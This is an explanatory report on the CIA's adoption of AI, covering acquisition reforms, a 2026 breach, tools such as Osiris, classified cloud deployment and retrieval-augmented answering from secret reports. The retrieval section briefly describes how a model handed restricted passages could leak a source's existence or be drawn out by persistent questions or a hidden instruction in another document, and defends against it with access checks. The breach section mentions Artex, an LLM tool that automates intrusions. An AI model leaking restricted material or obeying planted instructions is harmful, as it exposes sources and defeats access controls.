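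GAO did not blame the type of agreement for such failures. Defense officials told GAO that a well-written agreement cannot make up for a badly planned purchase. They also preferred standard contracts for many of their larger orders. Ten of the 18 weapon programmes in GAO's sample had moved or planned to move from prototype agreements to standard contracts, which officials said gave them a better view of costs and reduced the risk of overpaying.

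An older GAO audit offers some support for cutting reviews. HSToday's *Defense Department's Use of OTAs Has Spiked Significantly, GAO Finds* reports that contracting officials followed their review policies in nine of 11 prototype agreements. They skipped a higher-level review in the other two, including a $7.8 million agreement at DARPA, before Fragogiannis worked there. Officials later reviewed both and found no problems. Two cases are too few to prove that the reviews were unnecessary, but Fragogiannis's complaint about overbuilt compliance is at least plausible.

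These GAO audits deal mainly with money and records, but a 2019 Defense Department inspector general audit dealt directly with security, and its findings were worse. MeriTalk reported that department staff had used government purchase cards, which work much like company credit cards, to buy $32.8 million of commercial technology with cybersecurity flaws. The department's list of approved products also included risky items. Buyers rely on such a list to avoid investigating each product themselves, so one bad entry can lead to many risky purchases. The inspector general recommended that the department be required to assess supply-chain risks before adding a product to the list.

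The CIA could learn from its own purchases in the same way if it keeps good records. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) makes this case for AI in particular. Federal agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and many were buying types of products they had never bought before.

### The November 2026 breach

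On November 24, 2026, The New York Times reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system used by the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The system searches public and commercial material for useful intelligence. The breach exposed some of its unclassified contents, but officials and others familiar with the breach said classified material was safe (*US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, The Straits Times' reprint of the Times story, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, confirmed the breach through a separate source. A CIA official told the Washington Examiner that the problem had been resolved (quoted in Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports*, 2026).

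Officials have not disclosed what the hackers saw. Starks (2026), with help from Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, explained in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* that even public material can be revealing. A hacker who can see what analysts search for learns which subjects interest US intelligence and which it is neglecting. Starks's source said the exposure was limited.

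Some people familiar with the breach believed that the hackers had used Artex, a tool that a Chinese engineer released in 2026 to help organisations defend their networks. Artex uses a large language model to automate the steps of an intrusion. The FBI had warned that it could break into a network in under three hours, according to *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two people told the Times that early signs, including the use of Artex, suggested that China might be responsible. Investigators had not identified the hackers, and the use of Artex is weak evidence of China's involvement because anyone has been able to get the tool since July.

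No news report appears to link the breach to the CIA's new buying process. The Times and Starks don't mention the framework or say who supplied the system or when the agencies bought it. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) noted on November 25 that nobody had published how the hackers got in. Bernstein said such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay connected to the public internet. That would be true however the agencies bought them. The breach would count against faster buying only if the hackers had exploited something that the longer checks would have caught.

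### The risk of keeping old systems

Slow buying also creates security risks. Ratcliffe argued in June that the CIA could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology because none exists, and there is a good argument for his view. An agency that takes three years to replace a system has to defend the old one in the meantime, while its maker may stop issuing fixes and hackers will keep finding flaws. AI has made this problem worse. US officials told the Times that AI was in some cases uncovering software vulnerabilities that needed quick repairs, and hackers can look for the same vulnerabilities.

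A long assessment can make a new product less secure. If assessors spend nine months examining one fixed version of the startup's software, analysts may receive a product that lacks nine months of security fixes. The NSA has a related reason for buying more software as a continuing service. GovCIO Media & Research reported that this approach could help the agency update its tools more quickly and deal with technology debt, the problems that build up when an organization puts off upgrades.

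Faster purchasing won't remove old systems by itself, however. Moving data and retraining staff cost money, and an office may keep the old system running beside the new one. Amazon says that migration costs have kept some intelligence work on agencies' own computers, and in June it offered them up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving qualified work to its cloud. FedScoop reported that, according to Amazon, the CIA would look to use the programme. Amazon wants the business, but if it is right about the costs, faster contracting will not remove this obstacle. Until the CIA switches off the systems it is replacing, 400 acquisitions could also mean several hundred more products to monitor and update.

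The Cipher Brief's *The Intelligence Community's Acquisition Revolution*, an opinion article broadly favourable to the reforms, argues that the government needs to "buy smarter" as well as faster, with security designed into products from the start. For software that changes every week, this has to include a quick way to approve updates. Under the old process, a large update could reopen the security review, so offices had a reason to delay large updates. The streamlined authorization process might help security more with updates than with the initial purchase, if it lets a startup fix a serious flaw on the CIA's classified network within days. The CIA has not announced a target time for such fixes, though it has announced a six-month target for buying technology.

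## What does the CIA use AI for, and what does the "scale phase" mean?

Faster buying helps the CIA only if its officers use what it buys. Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, described the agency's progress with AI in a webinar on February 24, 2026, fifteen days after the agency announced the acquisition framework. Aerospace Corporation's *Federal Executive Forum* (2026) gives the date, and DataRobot's *Federal Executive Forum* lists Soong as a speaker.

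Soong said the CIA was entering the "scale phase" and had hundreds of AI projects underway, MeriTalk reported. The agency had rolled out an AI literacy programme to thousands of officers, deployed a chatbot and built a repository of models. It was now working out how to put AI into operation "responsibly at scale".

For an analyst, the scale phase mostly means that AI functions should move into the software they already use. During a trial, they might paste a report into a separate experimental program. Soong said the CIA was building chatbot-style interfaces, large language models and retrieval-augmented generation into analysts' daily work. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model to answer from.

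MeriTalk's account includes no threshold for the scale phase, such as half of all officers using AI every week. The closest thing to a target is Soong's aim of having officers spend 80 percent of their time thinking critically about intelligence instead of collecting it. "Collecting" here probably means searching material the agency already holds, since gathering secrets is the CIA's main job. The aim has no stated deadline or current figure for comparison, so outsiders can't tell how ambitious it is. Eighty percent of a 40-hour week is 32 hours, so AI would have to free 16 hours if officers now spend 16 thinking critically, but only four if they already spend 28.

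### Tools already in use

The best-documented tool is Osiris, a chatbot the CIA built for the whole intelligence community. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, discussed it in Bajak's *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (2024), an Associated Press interview that Fortune published. Osiris draws on public and commercially available material. By May 2024, thousands of analysts across 18 agencies were using it, and it was the only large language model project the CIA had disclosed. MeriTalk doesn't name the chatbot that Soong mentioned, which could be Osiris or a separate one for classified work.

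Mulchandani said the main use of language models was summarising. An analyst who follows Indonesian politics, for example, can't read every newspaper or watch every broadcast. The model condenses them, and the analyst goes to the originals that look important. Analysts still had to explain what data they cited and how they reached their conclusions.

The CIA also used other kinds of AI on foreign-language material, including video. The imaginary startup's software would do this sort of work, letting an analyst search hours of recordings for a name.

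Triage means sorting incoming material so that people see the most useful items first. CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* describes officers who monitor foreign social and digital media and use AI to sort through it. Jennifer Ewbank, a former head of the agency's digital directorate, included routine business operations among the uses of AI in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Ewbank, 2024). Better software for invoices or travel claims could save a lot of time in an organisation with staff all over the world.

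The CIA also uses AI in hacking. Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in September 2026 that AI gave cyber operations "speed and scale that would be unimaginable" without it, according to Otto. Ellis gave no example. AI could plausibly help hackers look for flaws in a foreign network or sort the files they take from it, but the CIA has confirmed neither use.

### Trials and the first AI-generated report

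Ellis gave the most specific count of projects in a speech on April 9, 2026, at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Politico's story, which Simple News Channel reposted as *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), instead said the agency "tested" 300 projects, for purposes such as translation and processing large datasets. If the projects were only tests, the CIA may have kept far fewer than 300.

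Ellis also said the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of the speech disagree about how much the AI did:

| Account | Description of the report |
|---|---|
| Politico | "autonomous" |
| Defense One | AI generated it |
| SCSP, the event's host | "AI-assisted" |
| Semafor | written without human involvement |

The host's description comes from SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the strongest claim of the four. All four descriptions could fit the same document. An AI system might have written every sentence after an officer chose the subject and sources, and another officer might have checked the text before anyone else read it. Ellis apparently didn't explain who did what, and the reports of his speech don't mention the document's subject or readers.

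The type of report is also unclear. Politico discussed it in a story about analysis, the work of assessing what foreign countries intend and can do. But Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blog post by someone who attended, called it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, which runs spies. That directorate's reports generally pass on what a source said, and analysts later weigh them against other evidence. Writing up an officer's notes in the standard format is much easier than judging whether Iran will close the Strait of Hormuz. The blog post is a weak source, though. Its text says the CIA doubled its reporting on foreign technology, but its table gives a 200 percent increase, which would mean tripling it.

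### Plans for coworkers and teams of agents

Ellis said that "within the next couple of years" every CIA analytic platform would include AI "coworkers", a classified form of generative AI. They would draft key judgments, edit text for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's analytic standards. They would also help with triage and flag trends for people to examine. GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that humans would stay involved in the process.

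Ellis promised that the coworkers wouldn't "do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with the first task on the list, because key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, and many readers read only those. An analyst who has reached a view and asks the software to put it in two clear sentences has done the thinking. But if the software reads 200 reports and proposes the conclusion, it has done a good part of the thinking, even if the analyst approves the result.

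AI agents would do more without supervision. Soong imagined officers arriving in the morning to find that agents had sorted the overnight intelligence and combined the important reports. He also thought agents might identify gaps in the CIA's intelligence and suggest ways to fill them. For example, if the agency had no recent reporting on a particular shipyard, an agent could propose looking for a source among the shipyard's suppliers. Soong described both uses as future possibilities, along with small models for officers with little or no internet connection.

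Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of agents and treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Four months earlier, *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), by a retired officer and two strategists from the CIA's digital directorate, was more tentative. It said that its concepts depended on substantial advances in AI, but that the early signs justified starting "concrete research and development initiatives". AI has improved quickly since then, and commercial agents already complete long software tasks, so a decade may prove a cautious estimate for the technology, though officers' trust in the agents could take longer to develop.

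### Why a project count doesn't measure adoption

In September 2017, Dawn Meyerriecks, then the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told a conference that the agency had 137 AI pilots, according to Nextgov's *What the CIA's Tech Director Wants from AI* (2017). Some tagged objects in video so analysts could focus on the important parts. Others tried to predict events such as a North Korean launch, which Meyerriecks said the agency could do "in pockets".

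Defense Daily's *CIA Closely Examining Artificial Intelligence But Not Ready To Buy In* reported that the agency would not use AI to help with decisions until it better understood why the software produced its answers. Meyerriecks was worried about the president's daily intelligence briefing, in which officers must connect each conclusion to evidence.

If the two counts are comparable, the number of projects rose from 137 to about 300 in eight years, or roughly 10 percent a year. Adoption must have grown much faster. In 2017, about 100 people came to the first meeting of the CIA's AI interest group, during their lunch hours. By 2026 the agency had a chatbot and an AI literacy programme for thousands of officers. This comparison isn't exact either, but it gives some idea of how far AI has spread.

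A project can be almost any size, from a tool that one programmer builds in three weeks for six analysts to a search system for the whole agency. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of projects across the government were pilots or had not been deployed. If the same were true at the CIA, only about 120 of its 300 projects would be in operation.

Successful scaling could even reduce the number of AI projects. Larry Taxson, who is responsible for delivering the CIA's digital capabilities, warned in January 2026 that the agency could not afford "a thousand bespoke solutions" doing much the same thing, according to ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026). Soong, who spoke at the same event, wanted offices to invent tools close to their own work and the agency to spread the best ones through shared systems. If 40 offices had each built a program to summarise foreign news, for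 example, replacing them with one good program for every analyst would leave 39 fewer projects but probably more users.

The number of regular users would therefore be more informative, especially as a share of the officers who have access. Training figures don't measure regular use, because an officer may finish a course and never open the chatbot again. Osiris's "thousands" of users were spread across 18 agencies, and the interview doesn't give separate figures for the CIA's analysts, or for daily users and people who tried it once.

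Officials have also given different accounts of how willing the workforce is to adopt AI. In 2024, Mulchandani said there wasn't much cultural resistance, but in January 2026 Soong said the biggest barriers to adoption were culture and talent, not technology. Both may have been right at the time, since officers who were happy to try an optional chatbot could still object when managers redesign their jobs around one.

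Hours saved would show whether the tools help their users. Ellis said in September that AI could cut tasks from hundreds of hours to hours. Cutting a task from 300 hours to three would save one person more than seven weeks of work, which would be a large gain for the agency if officers did the task every week but a small one if they did it once a year. The CIA would also need to subtract the time officers spend checking the output. Because a tool can look efficient when nobody catches its mistakes, the agency would need to publish error rates too, such as the share of machine translations that a linguist has to correct.

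The CIA could also report how many projects it closes and why. It has not said what became of the 137 pilots from 2017. Some presumably failed, which is normal for experiments, while others may have become ordinary tools that people no longer call AI. If the agency had closed almost none of its 300 projects from 2025 by the end of 2026, it might be continuing weak ones. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive who spoke at the SCSP conference, suggested judging success by scalability and completeness, which a list of projects doesn't show either.

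Officials may also have meant different things by "scale". Mulchandani said in May 2024 that the CIA was already using generative AI in production. SCSP had set a two-year timetable for getting past pilots and deploying such tools at scale, and he thought the CIA had beaten it by "a big margin". Twenty-one months later, when SCSP's two years were nearly over, Soong said the agency was entering the scale phase. The simplest explanation is that the CIA had a few working tools in 2024 and was still trying to spread them in 2026. In June 2026, Ratcliffe called the agency's adoption of AI "widespread", but the CIA text of his speech does not include the number of users.

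### The reorganisation

In that speech, Ratcliffe explained two changes to how the CIA organises its technology work. The agency created the Directorate of Mission Systems from the old Directorate of Digital Innovation, and it made the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which runs its hacking operations, a mission centre. Ratcliffe had already made the second change in October 2025, according to The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division*.

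A mission centre brings together people from across the CIA to work on one region or problem. The agency introduced these centres in 2015 and said they were "not tethered to any single directorate" (The Washington Times, 2015). The cyber centre had been part of the digital directorate since that year, but its head now reports directly to Ratcliffe, and the centre gets priority for staff and money. Former officials told The Record that the centre already had a huge budget and that its promotion was "a big deal".

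The new directorate has a narrower job than the old one because it no longer handles offensive cyber work or open-source intelligence. FedScoop reported that the cyber centre took over the offensive work, but did not say where the open-source work went. This gap matters because the AI uses that the CIA has discussed most openly, Osiris and the sorting of foreign media, are both open-source work.

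The directorate's "data sprint" may do more for AI than its reorganisation. Ratcliffe said the CIA would standardise its data and connect more of its collections. If three offices spell a Russian general's name in three different ways, a search may find only a third of the reports about him, and a language model that relies on that search will give an incomplete answer. But connecting the collections will be difficult. Mulchandani said in 2024 that the CIA often had to keep data separate for legal reasons, and sometimes for security.

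Ratcliffe also closed the Transnational and Technology Mission Center, which Burns had created partly to identify new technology the agency could use. Offices doing similar work took over its functions. The merger may have removed some duplication, but no mission centre now focuses on technology in general.

Analysts may have less reason to welcome the wider changes. *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (Intelligence Online, November 2026) reported that Ratcliffe was strengthening operations at the expense of analysis and that analysts had noticed. Many of the AI tools that officials describe are for analysts. If analysis also loses staff, the remaining analysts could have no more time to think, even if AI saves them hours of work.

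### Operations in Venezuela and Iran

Ratcliffe and Ellis have both cited successful operations as evidence of what the CIA can do with technology. The most prominent was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Ellis said cyber operations by the Center for Cyber Intelligence had built a "flawless intelligence picture", which let special forces find and seize Maduro within four minutes of landing.

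He did not explain how the hackers located Maduro or how the CIA confirmed the information. The hackers might have got into a guard's phone or a security camera, and a human source might have supplied the last detail. AI could have helped sort the data, or it might not have been used at all. President Trump attributed power cuts during the raid to a cyberattack, but experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain them.

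Ellis cited the raid to support the cyber centre's promotion, which had happened only about three months earlier. The extra staff and money may have helped, but the centre had already been running cyber operations for a decade. The new acquisition framework cannot have contributed, because the CIA announced it about a month after the raid.

Ratcliffe also credited the agency's intelligence for the US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which involved more than 120 aircraft. The strikes came before both the framework and the cyber centre's promotion, and he didn't connect them with AI in his speech.

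The April 2026 rescue of an American airman in southern Iran came after the framework. Iran had shot down his F-15E, and he avoided capture for about two days. Ratcliffe called the effort to find him a "technology-enabled search that only CIA could pull off", but did not name the technology.

The New York Post reported that the CIA had used a secret device called Ghost Murmur, which supposedly detects a heartbeat from miles away with quantum sensors. Ynet's *CIA's experimental 'Ghost Murmur' device reportedly helped locate downed pilot in Iran* reports that physicists told Scientific American this was almost certainly wrong. A heartbeat's signal is extremely weak, and other sources would interfere with it over such a distance.

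*Ghost Murmur* (2026), an article on Military.com, quotes Trump as saying US personnel could see "something moving" on a mountainside from as far as 40 miles away at night. That sounds more like a thermal camera than a heartbeat sensor. AI can pick out a moving person in hours of thermal video, much as Meyerriecks's pilot projects tagged objects in 2017, but an experienced operator watching the screen could have spotted him too.

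## How does a commercial AI model reach a CIA officer?

Osiris, the CIA's chatbot for public and commercial material, runs on models from several companies. In 2024, Nand Mulchandani declined to name the companies or say whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on its classified networks, according to Fortune (2024). The Washington Times (2025) reported that by April 2025 the CIA had generative AI tools on its top secret systems.

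Getting a commercial model onto the CIA's classified networks is difficult because companies build their models for the public internet, and those networks aren't connected to it. Yet Israel Soong said in February 2026 that officers could in some cases use a new model seven to ten days after its release. He credited partnerships with four major cloud providers for bringing in frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. MeriTalk doesn't name the providers or the models.

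### The cloud contracts

A cloud provider rents out computing power in its own data centres. In 2013, the CIA signed a contract worth up to $600 million over ten years with Amazon Web Services (AWS) for a private cloud behind the intelligence community's firewall. The deal survived months of protests by IBM (FCW, *CIA commits to the cloud*, 2016). Gus Hunt, then the agency's chief technology officer, wanted to keep data indefinitely because nobody can know a fact's value until a later one connects with it.

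Amazon opened its first top secret region, or group of data centres, in 2014 and a secret one in 2017, according to AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*. The top secret region is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the public internet. The contract also covered "sensitive compartmented information", according to the CIA's *C2E CSP Statement of Work* (2020), a draft for the successor contract. Officials divide such information into compartments, and even an officer with top secret clearance needs separate permission to read each one.

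That successor, the Commercial Cloud Enterprise or C2E, ended the CIA's reliance on a single cloud company. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) reported that in November 2020, AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle won the right to compete for orders from all the intelligence agencies over 15 years. Procurement documents put the value at "tens of billions" of dollars. The CIA would not confirm the winners' names or number, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*.

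Amazon was then the only one of the five with all the security approvals the work required, but its rivals have been catching up. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models in its top secret cloud. Google has clearance to run Gemini on secret and top secret work, according to Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini*. Oracle sells a similar service, according to Intelligence Community News' *OCI Gen AI available in Oracle’s Top Secret Classified regions*. These three and Amazon are probably Soong's four providers, which would leave out IBM.

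Having several clouds gives the CIA a wider choice of models. At a January 2026 event covered by ClearanceJobs, Larry Taxson said the next step was to integrate them. If each analyst's program is tied to one provider, the agency has to rebuild the program to use a better model from another. The providers are also starting to offer some of the same models. In March 2026, OpenAI signed a deal to sell its models to US agencies through Amazon's cloud for classified and unclassified work, Reuters reported.

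Amazon's credits of up to $1 billion, announced in June 2026, may have the opposite effect. The programme runs under the C2E contract, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026), and is open to all 18 intelligence agencies. An agency receives credits only for moves it completes. If the agencies split the full amount evenly until the programme ends in October 2030, each would receive about $56 million in credits, or roughly $13 million a year.

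Amazon says the credits will help agencies escape "rigid vendor lock-in", meaning dependence on the suppliers of their existing computers. But an agency that moves ten years of reports to AWS will also find it expensive to leave. The CIA could still use another company's model on those reports, though it would have to connect two classified clouds or keep a second copy of the data.

### From public release to a classified network

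Providers describe their classified clouds and the approvals they hold, and the CIA has said a little about what happens once a model is available inside the agency. But neither has published the whole procedure for getting a model to an officer.

The first step is to move the model across the air gap. The files are mainly the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers it learned in training, and the software that runs them. The providers don't explain in their announcements how they transfer these files, but the usual methods are a one-way link or a physical drive, with checks for malicious code and for changes to the files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, fills about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in a little over two hours.

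The model then needs computers powerful enough to run it. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that a chip shortage had made it harder for the CIA, the National Security Agency and others to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified clouds. Those versions required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which needs liquid cooling and large amounts of electricity, according to the story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Agencies had not set aside enough money for suitable data centres, and providers cannot quickly convert ordinary ones to classified use.

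The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips and the facilities to run them, but Congress still had to consent. It was also moving $800 million from other purposes to buy capacity sooner. Amazon had already promised to spend up to $50 billion on computing for federal agencies, but planned to break ground only in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies*, 2025). In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced plans for an AI cloud for intelligence and defence, in data centres accredited for the most sensitive work (Constantin, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, 2026). None of these projects could have relieved the shortage within weeks.

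The model then needs security testing and an authority to operate. Microsoft received authorization for 26 products in January 2025 for top secret work under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the spy agencies' rules for judging the risks of an IT system. One of them was the service that supplies OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) says that prompts and answers stay inside the top secret cloud and that OpenAI cannot see them. AWS makes similar promises about Bedrock, its service for Anthropic's Claude and other models. Bedrock also has an authority to operate in AWS's top secret cloud.

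These approvals cover a service that can host many models, so a new model may count as an update to an approved system and skip most of the review that a new product needs. The CIA has also been trying to speed up the reviews. Lakshmi Raman, the agency's AI chief, has described using AI to help with accreditation, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*.

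The CIA handles the remaining steps. Raman's office built a central platform for deploying models and a searchable repository of tools and datasets, she said in a 2025 speech covered in Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025). Soong later mentioned a model repository, which may be part of the same system. A programmer in one office could search the repository for an approved translation model instead of starting a new purchase. Taxson described offering "models as a service", in which many programs send requests to one shared copy of a model.

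Finally, an officer signs in and uses the model, perhaps without knowing which one it is. The network presumably checks the officer's identity and clearances first, although the CIA has not published its access rules for AI. Deciding which documents the model may read on the officer's behalf is harder than letting the officer use it, because the model itself contains no CIA secrets unless somebody has trained it on them.

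### How believable is seven to ten days?

The providers' announcement dates show much longer waits, though the waits have shortened. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. DefenseScoop reported that by May 2024, Microsoft had placed it in an isolated top secret cloud for the Defense Department to test. Microsoft's OpenAI service received its authorization in January 2025, eight months after the release of GPT-4o, the model it advertised.

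GPT-5.2 arrived much faster. OpenAI released it on December 11, 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026), which covers the company's secret and top secret clouds, is dated 35 days later, on January 15. A government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an Amazon secret region on November 22, 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). That was 54 days after Anthropic released the public version, but Amazon was also introducing Bedrock to the region at the time.

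Soong's figure could still be right. It applied only to "some cases", and MeriTalk doesn't say on which network. A week is quite plausible for an unclassified system, where the CIA can use a provider's ordinary government cloud. It could also be realistic for a small model whose maker publishes the weights, because the agency could download them and run them on chips it already has. Microsoft's authorization allows customers to bring such models into its top secret cloud.

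The chip shortage makes a seven-to-ten-day timeline doubtful for the largest models on classified networks, at least in the first half of 2026. Availability may still differ by network. In September, Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced three GPT-5.6 models for its main government cloud but did not mention its secret or top secret clouds.

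### How a model answers from secret reports

A commercial model arrives at the CIA without training on the agency's own reporting. Retrieval-augmented generation compensates by supplying relevant passages with each question. The CIA has not published the design of its system, but most such systems work in roughly the same way.

Suppose an analyst asks which foreign engineers have visited the Karsa missile plant, an imaginary site, since April 1. Long before the analyst asks, software has split every report into passages of a few hundred words and attached the report's number, date and classification to each one. Each paragraph of a US classified document normally has its own classification marking, so a passage that includes both secret and top secret paragraphs must be labeled top secret.

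A second program, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system stores these lists in an index, and when the analyst asks a question, it turns the question into numbers too. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the comparison:

| Text | Numbers | Match with the question |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's question | 0.8, 0.6 | |
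| "Two technicians from abroad toured the rocket-motor workshop" | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.96 |
| A report on fishing quotas | -0.6, 0.8 | 0 |

The system gets the score by multiplying the first numbers together, doing the same with the second numbers, and adding the results. For the technicians, that is 0.48 plus 0.48. The passage doesn't contain the words "engineers", "missile" or "plant", so an ordinary keyword search might have missed it.

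The system then picks the best few passages that the analyst has permission to read, gives them to the model, and tells it to answer only from them and cite the report behind each statement. The analyst might read that two technicians visited on April 14, see a report number beside the sentence, and open the report to check. Mulchandani said in 2024 that analysts had to be able to show "with absolute certainty" where information came from. A report number helps with that, but the analyst still has to confirm that the report supports the sentence.

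At first, agencies had to build some of this themselves. When Bedrock became available in Amazon's top secret cloud, it included a model for making embeddings but not yet Amazon's ready-made system for connecting documents to a language model.

### Why the access check has to come first

The best passage about Karsa might come from a spy inside the plant, and the analyst might have a top secret clearance but no permission to read the compartment that holds it. If the system gave the model the passage with an instruction not to reveal the details, the model might still write that "sensitive reporting confirms several visits". The analyst would then know that the CIA had a source close to the plant. Persistent questions or a hidden instruction in another document might draw out more. The safe approach is for ordinary software to remove the passage before it reaches the model.

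The system should also check permissions before it ranks the search results. If it picked the five best passages and then removed the forbidden ones, all five might come from the spy, and the analyst would get an empty answer even if they were allowed to read the sixth. Searching only the permitted passages prevents this, and it also avoids a suspicious gap that would reveal the existence of restricted material.

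Training a model on all the CIA's reports would make such a check impossible. What the model learned from every report would be mixed together in the same weights, and nobody can reliably switch off what came from one compartment when an officer who isn't cleared for it signs in. The agency would have to restrict the model to the few people cleared for everything in it. With retrieval, thousands of officers can share one model while each searches a different set of documents.

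### The data sprint

An access check depends on accurate and consistent labels. One CIA database might record a compartment by its abbreviation and another by its full name, while a third leaves the field blank. If the software blocks every unlabelled report, it will hide useful intelligence from people entitled to see it, but letting those reports through may expose a source.

This is a good reason for Ratcliffe's "data sprint", the effort to standardise the agency's data and connect its collections. The sprint also includes training for officers, according to the CIA's text of his June 2026 speech. Ratcliffe gave no deadline and did not say how much data already met the standards.

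Common standards would improve the answers as well as the security. A standard date format would make clear whether 04/03/2026 on a report about Karsa means April 3, which falls within the period the analyst asked about, or March 4, which doesn't. Consistent source numbers would show whether two reports of the same visit are independent or come from one person who spoke to two officers.

Before a model can use the CIA's data, Taxson said, the agency has to move it securely from scattered locations and process everything from tables to free text. He called this work plumbing. He also wanted the CIA to stop building a new app for every dataset and assemble its tools from shared parts. It could then write the access check once and test it thoroughly, instead of trusting dozens of separate versions.

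### Small models for officers without a connection

An officer in a hostile country may have no safe way to reach a classified cloud, and even an encrypted connection can attract attention. A model that the officer can use with little or no connectivity has to fit on a device they can carry. Soong said the CIA's next push was to deploy smaller models and AI agents that officers in remote or hostile places could use under those conditions.

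Memory is the main limit. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, needs 16 gigabytes (GB), more than many laptops can spare. Engineers can cut this to about 4 GB by rounding each parameter to fit in four bits, a technique called quantization. The file is somewhat larger than that because it also stores the scales used for rounding.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Meta's widely used Llama 3.1 8B uses about 131 kilobytes of this memory per token, which is a word or part of a word. A 6,000-word document comes to roughly 8,000 tokens and needs about 1 GB. A 60,000-word file would need more than 10 GB, over twice as much as the compressed model needs, unless the engineers compressed the working memory too.

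*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu et al., 2025) found that models could keep essentially all their accuracy when their parameters were rounded to four bits, as long as their intermediate calculations stayed at 16 bits. Compressing the models further carried significant risks.

Choosing a small model in the first place sacrifices more accuracy. In Alibaba's 2025 technical report on its Qwen3 models, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 67 percent on that year's AIME, a hard high-school mathematics contest, while the 235-billion-parameter version scored 82 percent. The gap in factual knowledge can be much wider. Google reported in 2025 that its 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 4 percent right on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The 12-billion-parameter version got 6 percent, and the much larger Gemini 2.0 Pro got 44 percent. Both small and large models have improved since then.

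An officer could therefore trust a small model more to translate or summarise a letter they give it than to answer a question about who runs a provincial police force. Retrieval would help the model answer such questions if the laptop held the right files. But the officer would then be carrying those files through checkpoints, and headquarters could not withdraw access to them if the laptop never connects to a network. The CIA would have to choose the files before the trip, taking into account that the police might seize the laptop.

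## How far can intelligence officers rely on AI?

The CIA's analysis has to meet the same standards whether or not an officer used AI to produce it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets these standards for all US spy agencies in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive doesn't mention AI, but its requirements are specific enough to show where a language model could help an analyst and where it could do harm.

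Analysis must be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. The directive adds nine rules of tradecraft, the working methods of analysts. Four of them matter most for AI:

| Rule | How a model can help check it | How a model can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Find claims that have no source | Cite a report that doesn't support the claim |
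| Express and explain uncertainty | Flag vague or conflicting terms | Write "likely" with no estimate behind it |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Mark sentences that mix them | Turn a source's guess into a fact |
| Assess alternative explanations | Suggest ones the analyst left out | Offer several versions of the same idea |

The rule on uncertainty is the easiest to automate. In an intelligence report, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. Analysts may not put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, so "we have high confidence that a coup is likely" breaks the rule. Software can catch that error, but it can't determine from the wording whether "likely" was the right estimate. To check that, the CIA would have to compare its estimates with what happened. If its AI-assisted reports called 100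 events very likely, between 80 and 95 of them should have happened.

Using AI to describe sources requires more care. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to take the description of a secret source from the original document, and to flag and explain any substantial change. Suppose a report on Karsa, the imaginary missile plant, comes from "an engineer with indirect access". A model tidying the prose might shorten this to "a well-placed source", and a policymaker would then give the claim far more weight than it deserves.

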